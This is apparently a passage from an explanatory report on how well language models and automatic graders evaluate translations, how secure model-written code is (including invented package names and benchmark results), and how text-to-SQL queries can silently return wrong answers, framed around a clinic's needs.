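A language model can judge a translation by the same procedure as a human annotator. Its prompt contains the source, the translation, instructions adapted from a scheme such as MQM, and often a few annotated examples. The model lists each faulty span and its severity, and a program converts the list into a score.

How well language models find translation errors depends heavily on the design of the system. An established prompt running on GPT-5.4 found 24.6% of the errors that Popov and colleagues' experts had marked. In the researchers' own best design, three models marked errors and another model merged the lists. This design found 60.3% of all errors and 82.0% of the severe ones, more than the third linguist in both cases, at roughly a twentieth of the cost. About 46% of its marks matched an expert's, close to the linguist's figure. The linguist was better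 at choosing which of two translations had the higher MQM score, with 75.3% correct against 69.3%. The researchers developed the design on these same translations, so the figures may overstate its performance, though several of its principles carried over to five other language pairs.

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, used a simpler set-up on nine European languages. One linguist per language marked the errors in 25 translated test questions. GPT-5.2 found 44% of those errors, GPT-4o-mini found 9% and Llama 4 found 8%. GPT-5.2's F1 score, which combines the share of errors it found with the share of its marks that were right, ranged from 0.34 in the worst language to 0.78 in the best. With so few questions per language, some of that spread is due to chance.

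Sending patients' letters to an outside company for checking may not be acceptable. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report in *CompactQE* that a viable alternative is to use open models with under 30 billion parameters, which an organisation can run on its own machines. The models' scores agreed with people's rankings of translation systems better than traditional learned metrics did.

### What the WMT competitions found

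WMT runs a yearly competition for automated graders. In 2025 it covered 16 language pairs, and the organisers chose source texts that were hard to translate. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, measured how closely the graders agreed with people in two ways. The system-level measure compares their verdicts on which of two translation systems is better, allowing for how certain each verdict is. The segment-level measure compares their verdicts on individual translations of the same passage, including ties. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and the scores reported here are averages over the 14 language pairs that had reference translations.

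| Grader | Uses a reference? | Agreement on systems | Agreement on single passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER (o3 as a judge) | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER (o3 as a judge) | No | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| YiSi-1 (similarity of meaning) | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF (overlap of letter sequences) | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET (2022) | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
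| COMETKiwi (2022) | No | 0.526 | 0.484 |

Model judges were best at choosing between systems, which would help a clinic pick a model. They were much worse at judging a single passage, which a clinic would need to do before handing over a particular leaflet. The organisers also tested a grader that was deliberately given only the translation, without the source or the reference. It scored 0.494 on single passages, level with GPT-4.1, even though without the source it could not detect that "every other day" had been mistranslated as "every day".

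The organisers were surprised that chrF and BLEU did so well, because trained metrics had been strong in recent years. They found no full explanation, but point to harder, longer and fewer passages and a wider range of languages. Noisy human marks may also have contributed, given how few errors WMT's annotators marked in the English–Russian comparison. COMET was at a particular disadvantage because some of the competing translation systems had been tuned towards metrics like it. On a selection of systems meant to deal with this, COMET's agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's hardly changed.

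TASER still improved by 0.05 on single passages when it was given a reference translation, and Google's MetricX-25 improved by about 0.015. References are useful for building a test, since the clinic can pay a translator to prepare them for 200 old leaflets. They don't help with a new leaflet, because a clinic that already had a reference translation would use it.

Agreement also varied by language. GPT-4.1's agreement on systems fell from 0.849 to 0.725 on the two pairs without references, English to Italian and English to Maasai. The lack of references cannot explain the drop, because GPT-4.1 had not used them on the other pairs either. On test sets designed to expose weaknesses, graders agreed poorly with people on languages with little training data. Graders also showed systematic gender bias, and some gave overly high scores to fluent text unrelated to the source.

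For 2026, WMT (2026) extended the competition to 21 language pairs, including Northern Sámi and Ligurian, and replaced references written from scratch with corrected machine translations or synthetic references. Because the languages, references and human marking all changed, scores from the two years cannot safely be compared. The organisers' findings, which *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites, are subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators", which agrees with what Guttmann and colleagues report.

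### Why an average hides critical errors

Suppose the clinic tests two models on 100 sentences. The first makes 30 minor errors and no major ones, so its average MQM score is −0.30 per sentence. The second makes four major errors and no others, so its average is −0.20. The second model scores better, although all four of its errors might be wrong doses. Averaging the scores removes the information about how severe each error was, so a better grader would not fix this.

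As with summaries, the risk also grows with length. If critical errors occur at random, at an average rate of one per 200 sentences, a 40-sentence leaflet has an 18% chance of containing at least one.

*Critical-error detection* checks only whether a translation contains a serious change of meaning, without giving a quality score. Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, tested detectors on three English–German datasets. Their more detailed prompts listed five kinds of critical error: reversed negation or sentiment, wrong numbers, wrong names, health or safety risks, and toxic language that the translation adds or removes. This list includes some errors that would not cause serious harm, such as a wrong name in a film review.

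Accuracy is a poor measure here because most translations are fine. In the WMT22 dataset, 951 of the 17,280 test pairs contain a critical error, so a detector that never raises an alarm is right 94.5% of the time. The researchers instead used the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect detector, 0 for one no better than chance and −1 for one that is always wrong:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

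TP is the number of bad translations the detector flags, and FN is the number it misses. TN is the number of good translations it passes, and FP is the number it wrongly flags. A detector that caught 80% of the WMT22 errors and wrongly flagged 5% of the good translations would have a TP of 761, an FN of 190, an FP of 816 and a TN of 15,513. Its accuracy would be 94.2%, slightly lower than that of a detector that flags nothing, but its MCC would be 0.59 instead of 0. More than half of its alarms would be false, even though it would rarely flag a good translation, because good translations far outnumber bad ones.

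| Detector | WMT21 (30% errors) | WMT22 (5.5% errors) | SynCED-EnDe 2025 (50% errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R-large, an older type of language model | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o, short instruction | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, short instruction | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini, short instruction | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini, after further training | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

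The near-perfect results on SynCED-EnDe are the least informative. Many of its errors are artificial and its examples were checked by hand, which makes the errors clearer. Half of its pairs are bad, and that alone raises the MCC. The imaginary detector above would score 0.76 on this dataset with the same hit and false-alarm rates.

Chopra and colleagues conclude that large language models outperform older types, and their results support this for GPT-4o-mini after further training. On WMT21 and WMT22, however, models given only an instruction did worse than XLM-R-large. Most of the roughly 170,000 training pairs came from WMT22, so the 0.92 score on that dataset partly reflects training on the same kind of error. On WMT21, where the researchers say the changes of meaning are subtler, no detector scored above 0.51. The tested models are also well behind current ones, and all the data is English–German,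 a pair with plenty of training text.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. When a detailed prompt told GPT-OSS-120B to prefer "no error" if uncertain, its MCC on WMT21 fell from 0.34 to 0.20 and its F1 on the bad translations fell from 0.55 to 0.17, which suggests that it had stopped flagging most of them. A clinic would want the model to flag a translation when uncertain, because an unnecessary check by a translator does less harm than a wrong dose.

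Small models are sometimes enough to detect translation errors. In a companion study, *How Small Can You Go?*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2025) trained models with under two billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. The best scored 0.88 on SynCED-EnDe, but only 0.42 on WMT22 and 0.39 on WMT21. Models this small could screen private documents locally, but they would miss many of the subtler errors.

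### Which translations can skip human review?

WMT's 2026 competition added a task close to the clinic's question. For each passage, a grader must judge whether the translation is free of errors, so that people can use it without further checks. WMT scores the answers by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC).

In the entry Garland and Berger (2026) describe in *Pterodactyl*, GPT-5.4 gives each translation a quality score without listing its errors, and the system passes every translation that scores above a cut-off. For development, they counted a passage as error-free if annotators had given it at least 85 out of 100 and marked no errors. The best cut-off on one year's data may not suit the next year's, so they looked for a prompt whose MCC changed little when the cut-off moved, even if its highest MCC was slightly lower.

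The researchers had no suitable data for Northern Sámi, and neither of them speaks the language. They took 2,000 passages, treated half as correct, and put random omissions, stray words and punctuation errors into the rest. They say this is nowhere near equivalent to real data, and a detector that spots random words may well miss a dose that is wrong but plausible. Often, nobody has properly tested automatic checkers in the languages where a clinic would most want to use one.

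A stricter cut-off lets fewer errors through but takes up more of the translators' time. "Error-free" in such data means only that an annotator marked no errors, and annotators miss many. The remaining risk would be acceptable for a party invitation, but dosage instructions still need to be checked by someone who reads both languages, at least until the clinic has measured how many critical errors its cut-off lets through.

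### When the test itself is a translation

Translation errors can also distort the results of other tests. Many benchmarks exist only in English, so researchers machine-translate them into other languages. A model may then fail a question because the translation changed it.

Thellmann and colleagues studied EU20, five English benchmarks that the translation service DeepL had translated into 20 European languages. In a Slovenian maths problem, DeepL changed feet to metres, which made the calculation wrong. In a Danish science question, it changed a shorter stopping distance to a shorter stopping time. In a French question about morality, it translated "wrong" as *faux*, which means factually false. In each case, a model had solved the English original but failed the translation.

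To estimate the overall effect, the researchers had four language models mark translation errors in three of the benchmarks. They compared these marks with eight models' answers to 651 translated questions. Their statistical analysis allowed for the language, the benchmark, the model answering, flaws in the English original, and whether that model had answered the English version correctly.

The model was 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points less likely to answer correctly when the translation had at least one marked error, depending on which judge marked the errors. Among questions the model had solved in English, the drop was 6.1 to 10.7 points. GPT-5.2, one of the judges, marked errors in the translations behind 63% of the answers. The drop based on its markings was 6.8 points, so the loss across all answers is about 4.3 points (0.63 × 6.8).

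The link may not be entirely causal, since questions that are hard to translate may also be hard to answer for reasons the controls miss. The judges' marks are imperfect too. But estimates based on xCOMET, a learned metric that marks errors, also showed a loss, of 4.6 points over all questions and 6.2 among those solved in English, although the first was only borderline significant.

The ranking of the eight models hardly changed when the researchers predicted their scores without translation errors, because the errors had lowered all the scores by similar amounts. Someone choosing a model for Slovenian patients could therefore still use a translated benchmark to compare models. But the gap between one model's English and Slovenian scores would be misleading, because part of it would come from DeepL's mistakes.

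## Is code that works also secure?

Code has an advantage over summaries and translations because a grader can run it. If the clinic's dose calculator should return 200 mg for a 20 kg child at 10 mg per kilogram, a few lines of test code can check that it does. The test needs no reference program, since any program that returns the right doses will pass, however it is written.

Passing a test shows only that the program gave the right answers to the inputs in that test, and security flaws usually involve inputs that nobody expected. The calculator might also keep a log, with one line for each dose and the nurse's note beside it. If a note contains a line break, the text after it appears as a separate entry, so anyone who can type a note can forge a line such as "Dr Sousa approved 500 mg". Programmers call this flaw *log injection*. The calculator would still pass every test of its arithmetic,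 so the pharmacist would have no reason to suspect a fault.

A *security test* runs the program on an attack input, here a note containing a line break, and checks whether the attack works. A program that did nothing would pass this test, so testers need both functional and security results for the same program.

### Counting programs that work and programs that are secure

A model may write a different program each time, so researchers sample several and estimate the chance of success. The standard measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. If c of n sampled programs pass, then:

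pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the probability that k programs picked from the sample all fail. With k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n. Researchers average the result over all the problems in a benchmark.

*func@k* applies this formula to programs that pass the functional tests, and *func-sec@k* to programs that pass both the functional and the security tests. The *functionality-security gap* is func@k minus func-sec@k. In this invented example, a model writes ten programs for each of two problems:

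| Problem | Programs | Work | Work and are secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a login token | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Write a log entry | 10 | 10 | 1 |

For a single attempt, func@1 is (0.8 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.90 and func-sec@1 is (0.6 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.35, so the gap is 0.55.

With three attempts, func@3 is 1, because only two login programs fail and any three include at least one that works. For func-sec@3, the login problem gives 1 − 4/120 = 0.97 and the log problem gives 1 − 84/120 = 0.30, for an average of 0.63. The gap therefore shrinks to 0.37.

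The *conditional vulnerability rate* is the share of working programs that are insecure. Here 11 of the 18 working programs are insecure, so the rate is 61%. It does not depend on how many attempts the user gets.

Extra attempts only help someone who can tell the secure program from the others. With only functional tests, the pharmacist would see three working programs and have no basis for choosing between them, so the single-attempt figures are a better guide to the clinic's situation.

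### Thirty-two models on the same problems

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models from seven families to see how the gap changes as models develop. Google's and OpenAI's models are proprietary. The other five families (Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax) are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The researchers tested three successive versions of each family's flagship and any smaller, cheaper models it had.

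The problems came from *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 119 problems in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. They cover 31 types of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue. The model receives the start of a function, a comment describing what it should do and the libraries it may use, and completes the function. The prompts in this study did not mention security. Each model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers ran all 380,800 resulting programs against a functional test and an attack.

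Among the newest flagship models, the gap at one attempt ranged from 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, meaning that between 13% and 28% of each model's programs would work but still be open to attack. Every model family had narrowed its gap significantly since its first version, at one attempt or at 50, but none had closed it.

The gap can make progress look smaller than it is. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, func@1 rose from 0.69 to 0.94, while the gap fell only from about 0.31 to 0.28. The share of working programs that were insecure, which is the gap divided by func@1, fell from about 44% to 30%. The gap shrank less than this share because the newer model wrote many more working programs.

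The study that introduced the gap, *Smarter, but Not Safer* (Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, 2026), followed 12 models from the GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama families. According to de Moura and colleagues, it found that the gap narrowed for GPT and Claude but not for Llama, the only open-weight family it covered. That contrast disappears in a comparison with five open-weight families, all of which narrowed their gaps. Price does not reliably predict the gap either. Smaller models did not differ significantly from their flagships in 13 of 22 comparisons, and were less secure in eight of the other nine. In the ninth, Gemini 3.7 Flash had a narrower gap than Gemini 3.1 Pro at one attempt.

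### Weaknesses that persist and weaknesses that return

Log injection stayed near its maximum rate in every version of every model family. *HTTP response splitting* did too, except in OpenAI's models. In this related flaw, a line break in the user's text lets an attacker add instructions to the reply that a web server sends to a browser. GPT-5 avoided it in more than half of its working programs, but its successor lost part of that gain. Removing line breaks from the input would prevent either flaw, so the difficulty of the fix does not explain the high rates.

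Some newer models also wrote insecure code where older ones had not. For a text-search problem, earlier flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek used a plain search. The newest ones treated the user's search term as a regular expression, a notation for describing text patterns. Someone who controls both the pattern and the text can choose a pair that takes so long to match that the program hangs. Regular expressions also make the search more powerful for honest users, which may be why the code passed the functional tests so easily.

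Some newer models also got worse at handling arithmetic and memory. None of GPT-4o's working programs read beyond the end of a block of memory, but some of those from OpenAI's newest models did. Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs almost never let a whole number grow too large for its storage, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's did so more often than those of any other family's newest model. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, wrote less secure code than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 worst types of weakness.

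Several of these types were tested with only one or two problems, so the results may not hold for other code with the same weakness. The overall improvement may also be overstated, because CWEval is older than most of the models and may have been in their training data. But having seen the problems in training cannot explain why a newer model does worse on them. A clinic that switches to a new version therefore has reason to repeat its security tests, even if the average score has risen.

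### The same weakness in different languages

Even within code generation, the security risk depends heavily on the programming language. Many websites issue a signed token when someone logs in, and later check the signature to make sure nobody has forged or altered the token. Across all 32 models, 73% of the working Go programs that checked such signatures were insecure, compared with 71% in C and 4% in Python.

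The researchers read a sample of the programs to find out why. The insecure ones checked the signature with the right key but accepted any of several signing algorithms, rather than only the one the website uses. Python's library requires the programmer to name the algorithm when reading a token, so almost every Python program named one.

Python programs were less secure than JavaScript ones where the Python library was less strict. When programs had to load data from YAML, a common format for settings files, 80% of the working Python programs were insecure and none of the JavaScript ones were. Most of the Python programs used an unsafe loader supplied in the problem, while the JavaScript loader was safe by default. The models seem to use whatever approach the library or the prompt makes easiest. The clinic could therefore give the model a safe library to start from, and its profile for code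 should record the language and libraries as well as the model.

### Scanning code and attacking it

An easier way to look for weaknesses is *static scanning*, in which a tool reads the code without running it and flags patterns known to be insecure. In *SecurityEval Dataset*, which describes an early test set, Siddiq and Santos (2022) had GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, complete samples that invited particular weaknesses. De Moura and colleagues report that the scanner CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of Copilot's code, while people who inspected the code found it in 73.84%. The scanner therefore missed at least three-quarters of the cases that people found. The model is long out of date, but a security score that comes only from a scanner can still be far too favourable.

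Scanners miss flaws that match none of their rules. They also raise false alarms when harmless code resembles an insecure pattern. They do not check whether the program works, so a program that does nothing passes the scan.

A successful attack is much stronger evidence of a vulnerability than a pattern match. But security tests cover only the attacks that somebody wrote, and they require running the code, which often means setting up a database or web server. The tests can also be poor. For *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) had security experts review existing tests for known vulnerabilities. Many of the tests inspected the program's text instead of its behaviour, so a program could sometimes pass because it contained the right comment. The experts rewrote them and kept a security test only if the vulnerable program failed it and the repaired one passed.

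A third method uses a *solver*, a program that searches for numbers that would make a calculation go wrong. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, applied one to code that reserves memory for a list. A list of 1,073,741,825 four-byte numbers needs 4,294,967,300 bytes. A 32-bit counter cannot hold that number and wraps round to 4, so the program reserves four bytes and then writes far beyond them. Six widely used scanning tools together missed 88 of the 90 flaws the solver had proved.

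Blain and Noiseux founded the company behind the solver-based detector. The comparison favours the detector because it had already found all 90 flaws used in the test, and nobody measured how many flaws it missed. The proof assumes 32-bit arithmetic, so the same line of code can be harmless on a machine that calculates sizes in 64 bits. Still, when Blain and Noiseux selected seven flaws and tried to exploit them, six produced a real fault.

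### Packages that do not exist

In code, unsupported statements can include references to invented software. Most programs rely on *packages*, ready-made code that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model may tell the pharmacist to install a package that has never existed. Usually the installation fails and the pharmacist notices. But almost anyone can publish a package, so an attacker can find out which names models tend to invent and publish malicious code under one of them. The pharmacist's installation then succeeds and installs the malicious code. This attack is called *slopsquatting*.

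Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist at the time. In an earlier study of models from 2023 and 2024, the average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the new test, had a rate of 4.8%. Leading open models may therefore have caught up, but commercial models have hardly improved on the best 2024 result of 3.6%.

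The models rank differently depending on whether invented package names are counted per package mentioned or per answer. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mentioned, 5.0%, but the lowest share of answers containing an invented name, 2.2%. It declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the questions, and those responses could not contain an invented package name.

Churilov also had to correct earlier versions of the results, and this lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The earlier count had treated some correct references as inventions because a Python package can have two names. Programmers install "scikit-learn", for example, but refer to it in their code as "sklearn". Names that no registry would accept, and packages published shortly before the test, had also inflated the count.

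Attackers do not yet seem to exploit most of these names. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had been registered about six months later, at least one with malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the others to reserve them. But the models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware. All five models invented 104 of the names, so an attacker who registered one of those could reach users of several companies' models, though the registries block some of them.

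The models in this test answered without looking anything up, and a system that can search the registry might do much better. A search would not be enough to protect the clinic, though, because malicious packages can appear in the registry too. A list of approved packages would protect the clinic from both nonexistent and malicious packages.

### Is human code more secure?

An insecure program from a model matters less if a person would have written an equally insecure one. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) took 787,562 functions that people had written for public projects in Python, Java and C. They had three models per language write each function from its description and first line, then scanned the human and model versions with Semgrep.

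| Language | Human functions with a finding | Generated functions with a finding, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 5.7% to 8.0% |
| Java | 3.0% | 6.1% to 19.6% |
| C | 8.9% | 6.7% to 9.4% |

The models did worse than people in Python and Java, and about equally well in C. But people's C code had more of the most serious findings than any model's, with 13,565 compared with 5,941 to 11,491 for the models. Most of the difference came from buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than the reserved memory can hold.

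However, human C functions averaged 26 lines and generated ones 11. Per thousand lines, the human code had roughly 1.8 serious findings, the best model, gpt-oss-20B, had about 1.5, and the worst, DeepSeek-Coder, had nearly 6. Shorter code would be an advantage if it did the same job, but Improta and colleagues think the models often left out error handling and input checks. They could not test whether any of the functions worked, because no tests exist for hundreds of thousands of functions from public projects.

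These generators are old or small, so the researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 difficult problems. Its functions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java. The scanner flagged 30.2% of Claude's functions and 22.7% of the human versions. The difference was clearest in Python, where it flagged 28.0% of Claude's functions and 15.5% of the human ones, and was not significant in Java. But the researchers had chosen problems on which at least two of the older models had produced the same kind of fault. This probably biases the comparison against any model that tends to produce similar faults, so the result is weak evidence that Claude generally writes less secure code than people do.

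### Do whole projects give a different result?

One objection to CWEval is that it tests single functions, while real programs consist of many connected parts. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), an early test of larger programs, had models write complete server applications. Attacks succeeded on around half of the working applications.

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of size directly. For each of 150 real vulnerabilities, they removed code from the project in three ways: only the functions around the flaw, the whole files that contained it, or a large part of the project. A coding agent, a model that can read files and run commands over many steps, then had to rebuild the missing code from a description of what it should do. This gave 450 problems in seven programming languages. The smallest removals averaged 155 lines and the largest averaged 4,120.

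Six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the problems, but the highest rate for code that was both working and secure was only 25.1%, from Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol produced working code for 89.1% of the problems and code that was also secure for 24.7%. This gap of 0.64 is about five times its gap on CWEval.

The size of the task does not explain the difference. Agents that rebuilt a large part of a project wrote secure code at least as often as agents that filled in a single function, although fewer of their programs worked. One possible reason for the difference is that existing code leads the agent to restore the flawed design. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tests this influence on 20 problems from C and C++ projects, keeping the request the same and changing whether similar code elsewhere in the project is secure.

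The choice of problems matters more, because Wu and colleagues picked places where human programmers had already made a serious mistake and favoured those that needed a large repair. Much everyday code offers no opportunity for such mistakes, so 25.1% does not measure the share of all agent-written code that is secure. In some of the 120 failures that the experts examined, agents had reproduced the original project's code from memory, including its flaw. The team that develops Qwen also helped create the benchmark, and a Qwen model helped write its tests and descriptions, though that model ranked in the middle.

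In one of the failures, the model Kimi K3 had to rebuild a feature that imports archives of YAML files. It wrote 207 lines, ran 33 checks of its own and fixed a bug they revealed. The code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it used a loader that executes instructions hidden in an uploaded file. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe loader.

### Does it help to ask for secure code?

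The other objection is that these prompts never asked for security. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with four agents, adding a sentence to the prompt that asked for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Model | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, with reminder | Working programs that were insecure, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | 72% → 47% |
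| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | 76% → 56% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | 75% → 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | 76% → 73% |

For three of the four models, the security reminder had a large effect and barely reduced the amount of working code. These models could evidently avoid many flaws that they left in when the prompt didn't mention security. Results without a reminder therefore show how the models respond to a careless request, and the clinic should test with the instructions it will actually use.

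Older models gained less. In Blain and Noiseux's test of five models on 50 requests, telling the models to follow good security practice only reduced the share of insecure programs from 64.8% to 60.8%, and memory flaws hardly changed. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) compared three prompting methods against further training on secure code. Further training worked best, but no method removed the weaknesses across all models, and some fixes introduced new ones, often in the code added to check the user's input.

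More specific instructions can help more, at least when their author knows what the test will attack. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports small trials, on 28 BaxBench applications, of a reminder written to match the security tests. In one trial, the secure share of working applications rose from 17 of 26 to 23 of 27. In another, it rose from 18 of 24 to 15 of 18, but only because fewer applications worked, and three fewer were both working and secure.

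Another option is to ask a model to review the finished code. When Blain and Noiseux asked models to review 89 of their own flawed programs for security, the models recognised 70 as vulnerable. Every program in that test was flawed, so the result does not show how often a model would wrongly flag secure code. A different model may be a better reviewer than the one that wrote the code. In Wu and colleagues' main test, 198 of the 450 problems were solved securely by at least one of the six agents, while the best single agent solved 113.

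Even with the reminder, models still wrote some insecure programs, especially ones that revealed data they should have withheld. Without the reminder, only one of 144 attempts at such problems produced code that both worked and was secure. Any well-written program protects memory, but a model cannot infer who may see which data from a description of what the program should do. If receptionists must not see psychiatric diagnoses, the clinic has to state that rule in the request, then test it by logging in as a receptionist and trying to open a diagnosis.

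## Does a query that runs answer the question that was asked?

A grader can run a database query as easily as a dose calculator, but the query's output is harder for the user to check. The pharmacist can try the calculator on a child whose dose she already knows, but the clinic's manager queries the database because she doesn't know the answer. If the query returns 140 when the correct answer is 80, she has little to compare it with.

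### From a question to a result

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each row records one thing, such as a sale, and each column records one fact about it. Suppose the clinic sells medical supplies by post and has a table called `sales`:

| sale_id | patient | amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | $100 |
| 2 | Ben | $60 |
| 3 | Carla | $20 |

A table called `deliveries` has one row for each parcel:

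| sale_id | sent_on |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 March |
| 2 | 5 March |
| 3 | 4 March |

Ben's order went out in two parcels, and Ana's has not gone out yet. The manager asks, "What is the total value of the sales we have sent out?" The model receives her question and the *schema*, a description of the tables and columns, and writes a query:

```
SELECT SUM(sales.amount)
FROM sales JOIN deliveries
  ON sales.sale_id = deliveries.sale_id
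```

`JOIN` pairs each sale with every delivery that has the same sale number, and `SUM` adds up the amounts. The database therefore works from these rows:

| sale_id | patient | amount | sent_on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ben | $60 | 3 March |
| 2 | Ben | $60 | 5 March |
| 3 | Carla | $20 | 4 March |

The query returns $140 instead of $80 because it counts Ben's sale once for each parcel. The wrong total is believable, since it is less than the clinic's total sales of $180. Someone who glanced at the query would also see the right tables and columns, linked correctly.

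A correct query checks whether each sale number appears among the deliveries, without pairing any rows:

```
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM sales
WHERE sale_id IN (SELECT sale_id FROM deliveries)
```

### How a query goes wrong without failing

A join can lose rows as well as repeat them, which is one way the manager's query about overdue eye examinations could miss patients.

The model may also choose the wrong table or column. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes a test question that asks for schools in Riverside. The database lists Riverside as a district, a county and a city, and the query returns six, sixty or seven rows depending on which column it searches. The model may get filters wrong too. SQL's `BETWEEN` includes both end values, so a query that uses it for "more than 10 and less than 20" also matches 10 and 20.

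Sometimes the problem is the question itself. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) calls a question *ambiguous* if at least two queries that can give different results would each answer it correctly, and *unanswerable* if no query would. "List recent courses" is ambiguous because "recent" could mean different periods. "Which sales did we make in March?" is unanswerable from the clinic's two tables because neither records when a sale took place. A model might use the delivery date instead and return a plausible-looking list.

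If the model misspells a column name, the database returns an error and the manager knows something went wrong. The other mistakes here produce a query that runs. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, call these "deceptive failures". They are silent for anyone who cannot read SQL, which includes most people who need a text-to-SQL system.

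### Do models ask when they should?

Sullutrone and colleagues tested whether models ask for clarification or explain that they cannot answer. Nine open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5 held short conversations with a simulated user about answerable, ambiguous and unanswerable questions. Each ambiguous question had two possible meanings, and the user meant one of them. The model could ask up to three clarifying questions before it had to write a query or explain what was missing.

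On one of the two datasets, the models classified each question and then relied on that classification. They wrote the right query for 53.7% of the ambiguous questions and gave an acceptable explanation for 82.4% of the unanswerable ones. They classified about half of the ambiguous questions as answerable, and asked for clarification in only 15% of those conversations. When given the correct category, the models asked in 80% of them.

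Even with the correct category, the models got only 20.3% of the ambiguous questions right when they had to answer at once, compared with 64.6% when they could ask the user for clarification. After a relevant reply, the models' queries were nearly as accurate as when the researchers had stated the intended meaning in advance. However, the models often failed to notice that they needed to ask.

These conditions were fairly easy for the models. They were told that some questions would be ambiguous or unanswerable, and the simulated user never gave a vague or mistaken reply. But experts judged only 83.1% of a sample of the reference queries correct, so some of the answers marked wrong may have been right.

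Xu and colleagues tested a subtler ambiguity, in how to calculate a figure. Suppose one film costs $6 to rent for two days and another costs $6 for six days. "The average rental price per day" could mean the average of the two daily prices, which is $2.00, or the average price divided by the average rental period, which is $1.50.

The researchers wrote 204 sets of three requests. One request in each set left such a choice open, and the other two each specified one reading. The researchers instructed the models to state any important assumption and to supply queries for other readings. Among the sets where a model answered both specific requests correctly, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave both readings of the open request in 58%, GPT-6 Sol in 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 31% and GPT-6 Luna in 15%. A model that left out a reading could usually compute it when asked directly, so improving a model's SQL would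 not necessarily fix these omissions.

Ties were the hardest case. If a user asks for the top ten and two entries share tenth place, the query has to drop one or return eleven. No model gave both interpretations for more than one of the 22 sets about ties.

According to Xu and colleagues, Snowflake's Cortex Analyst rejects questions that it classes as ambiguous, while Databricks' Genie asks for clarification if it has been configured to. When such assistants do answer, they give one reading and state it. Xu and colleagues instead had a model first decide whether a request was ambiguous, and then answer each reading separately. The share of ambiguous requests that received an answer for every reading was 29 to 63 percentage points higher than when the model gave a single answer, and precision on clear requests did not fall. The clinic could get much of the benefit by displaying both figures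 and how each was calculated.

Another safeguard is to check the query before showing the result. As *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out, a live user's question comes with no reference query, so the checker has only the question, the query and the database. Alrashed and colleagues at Google tried two methods. One translates the query back into ordinary language and looks for changes in meaning, and the other runs the query on small invented tables. The methods flagged 64% of a leading system's errors, and the system could then decline to answer in those cases. The other 36% would still have reached the user as ordinary results.

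### Three ways to grade a query

*Exact match* is the share of a model's queries whose text is identical to that of a reference query. This measure rejects many correct queries. For example, *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) notes that a query with the same conditions in a different order scores 0, even though it returns the same result.

*Execution accuracy*, the usual measure, runs both queries on the same database and compares the results:

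EX = (number of questions where the two results match) / (number of questions)

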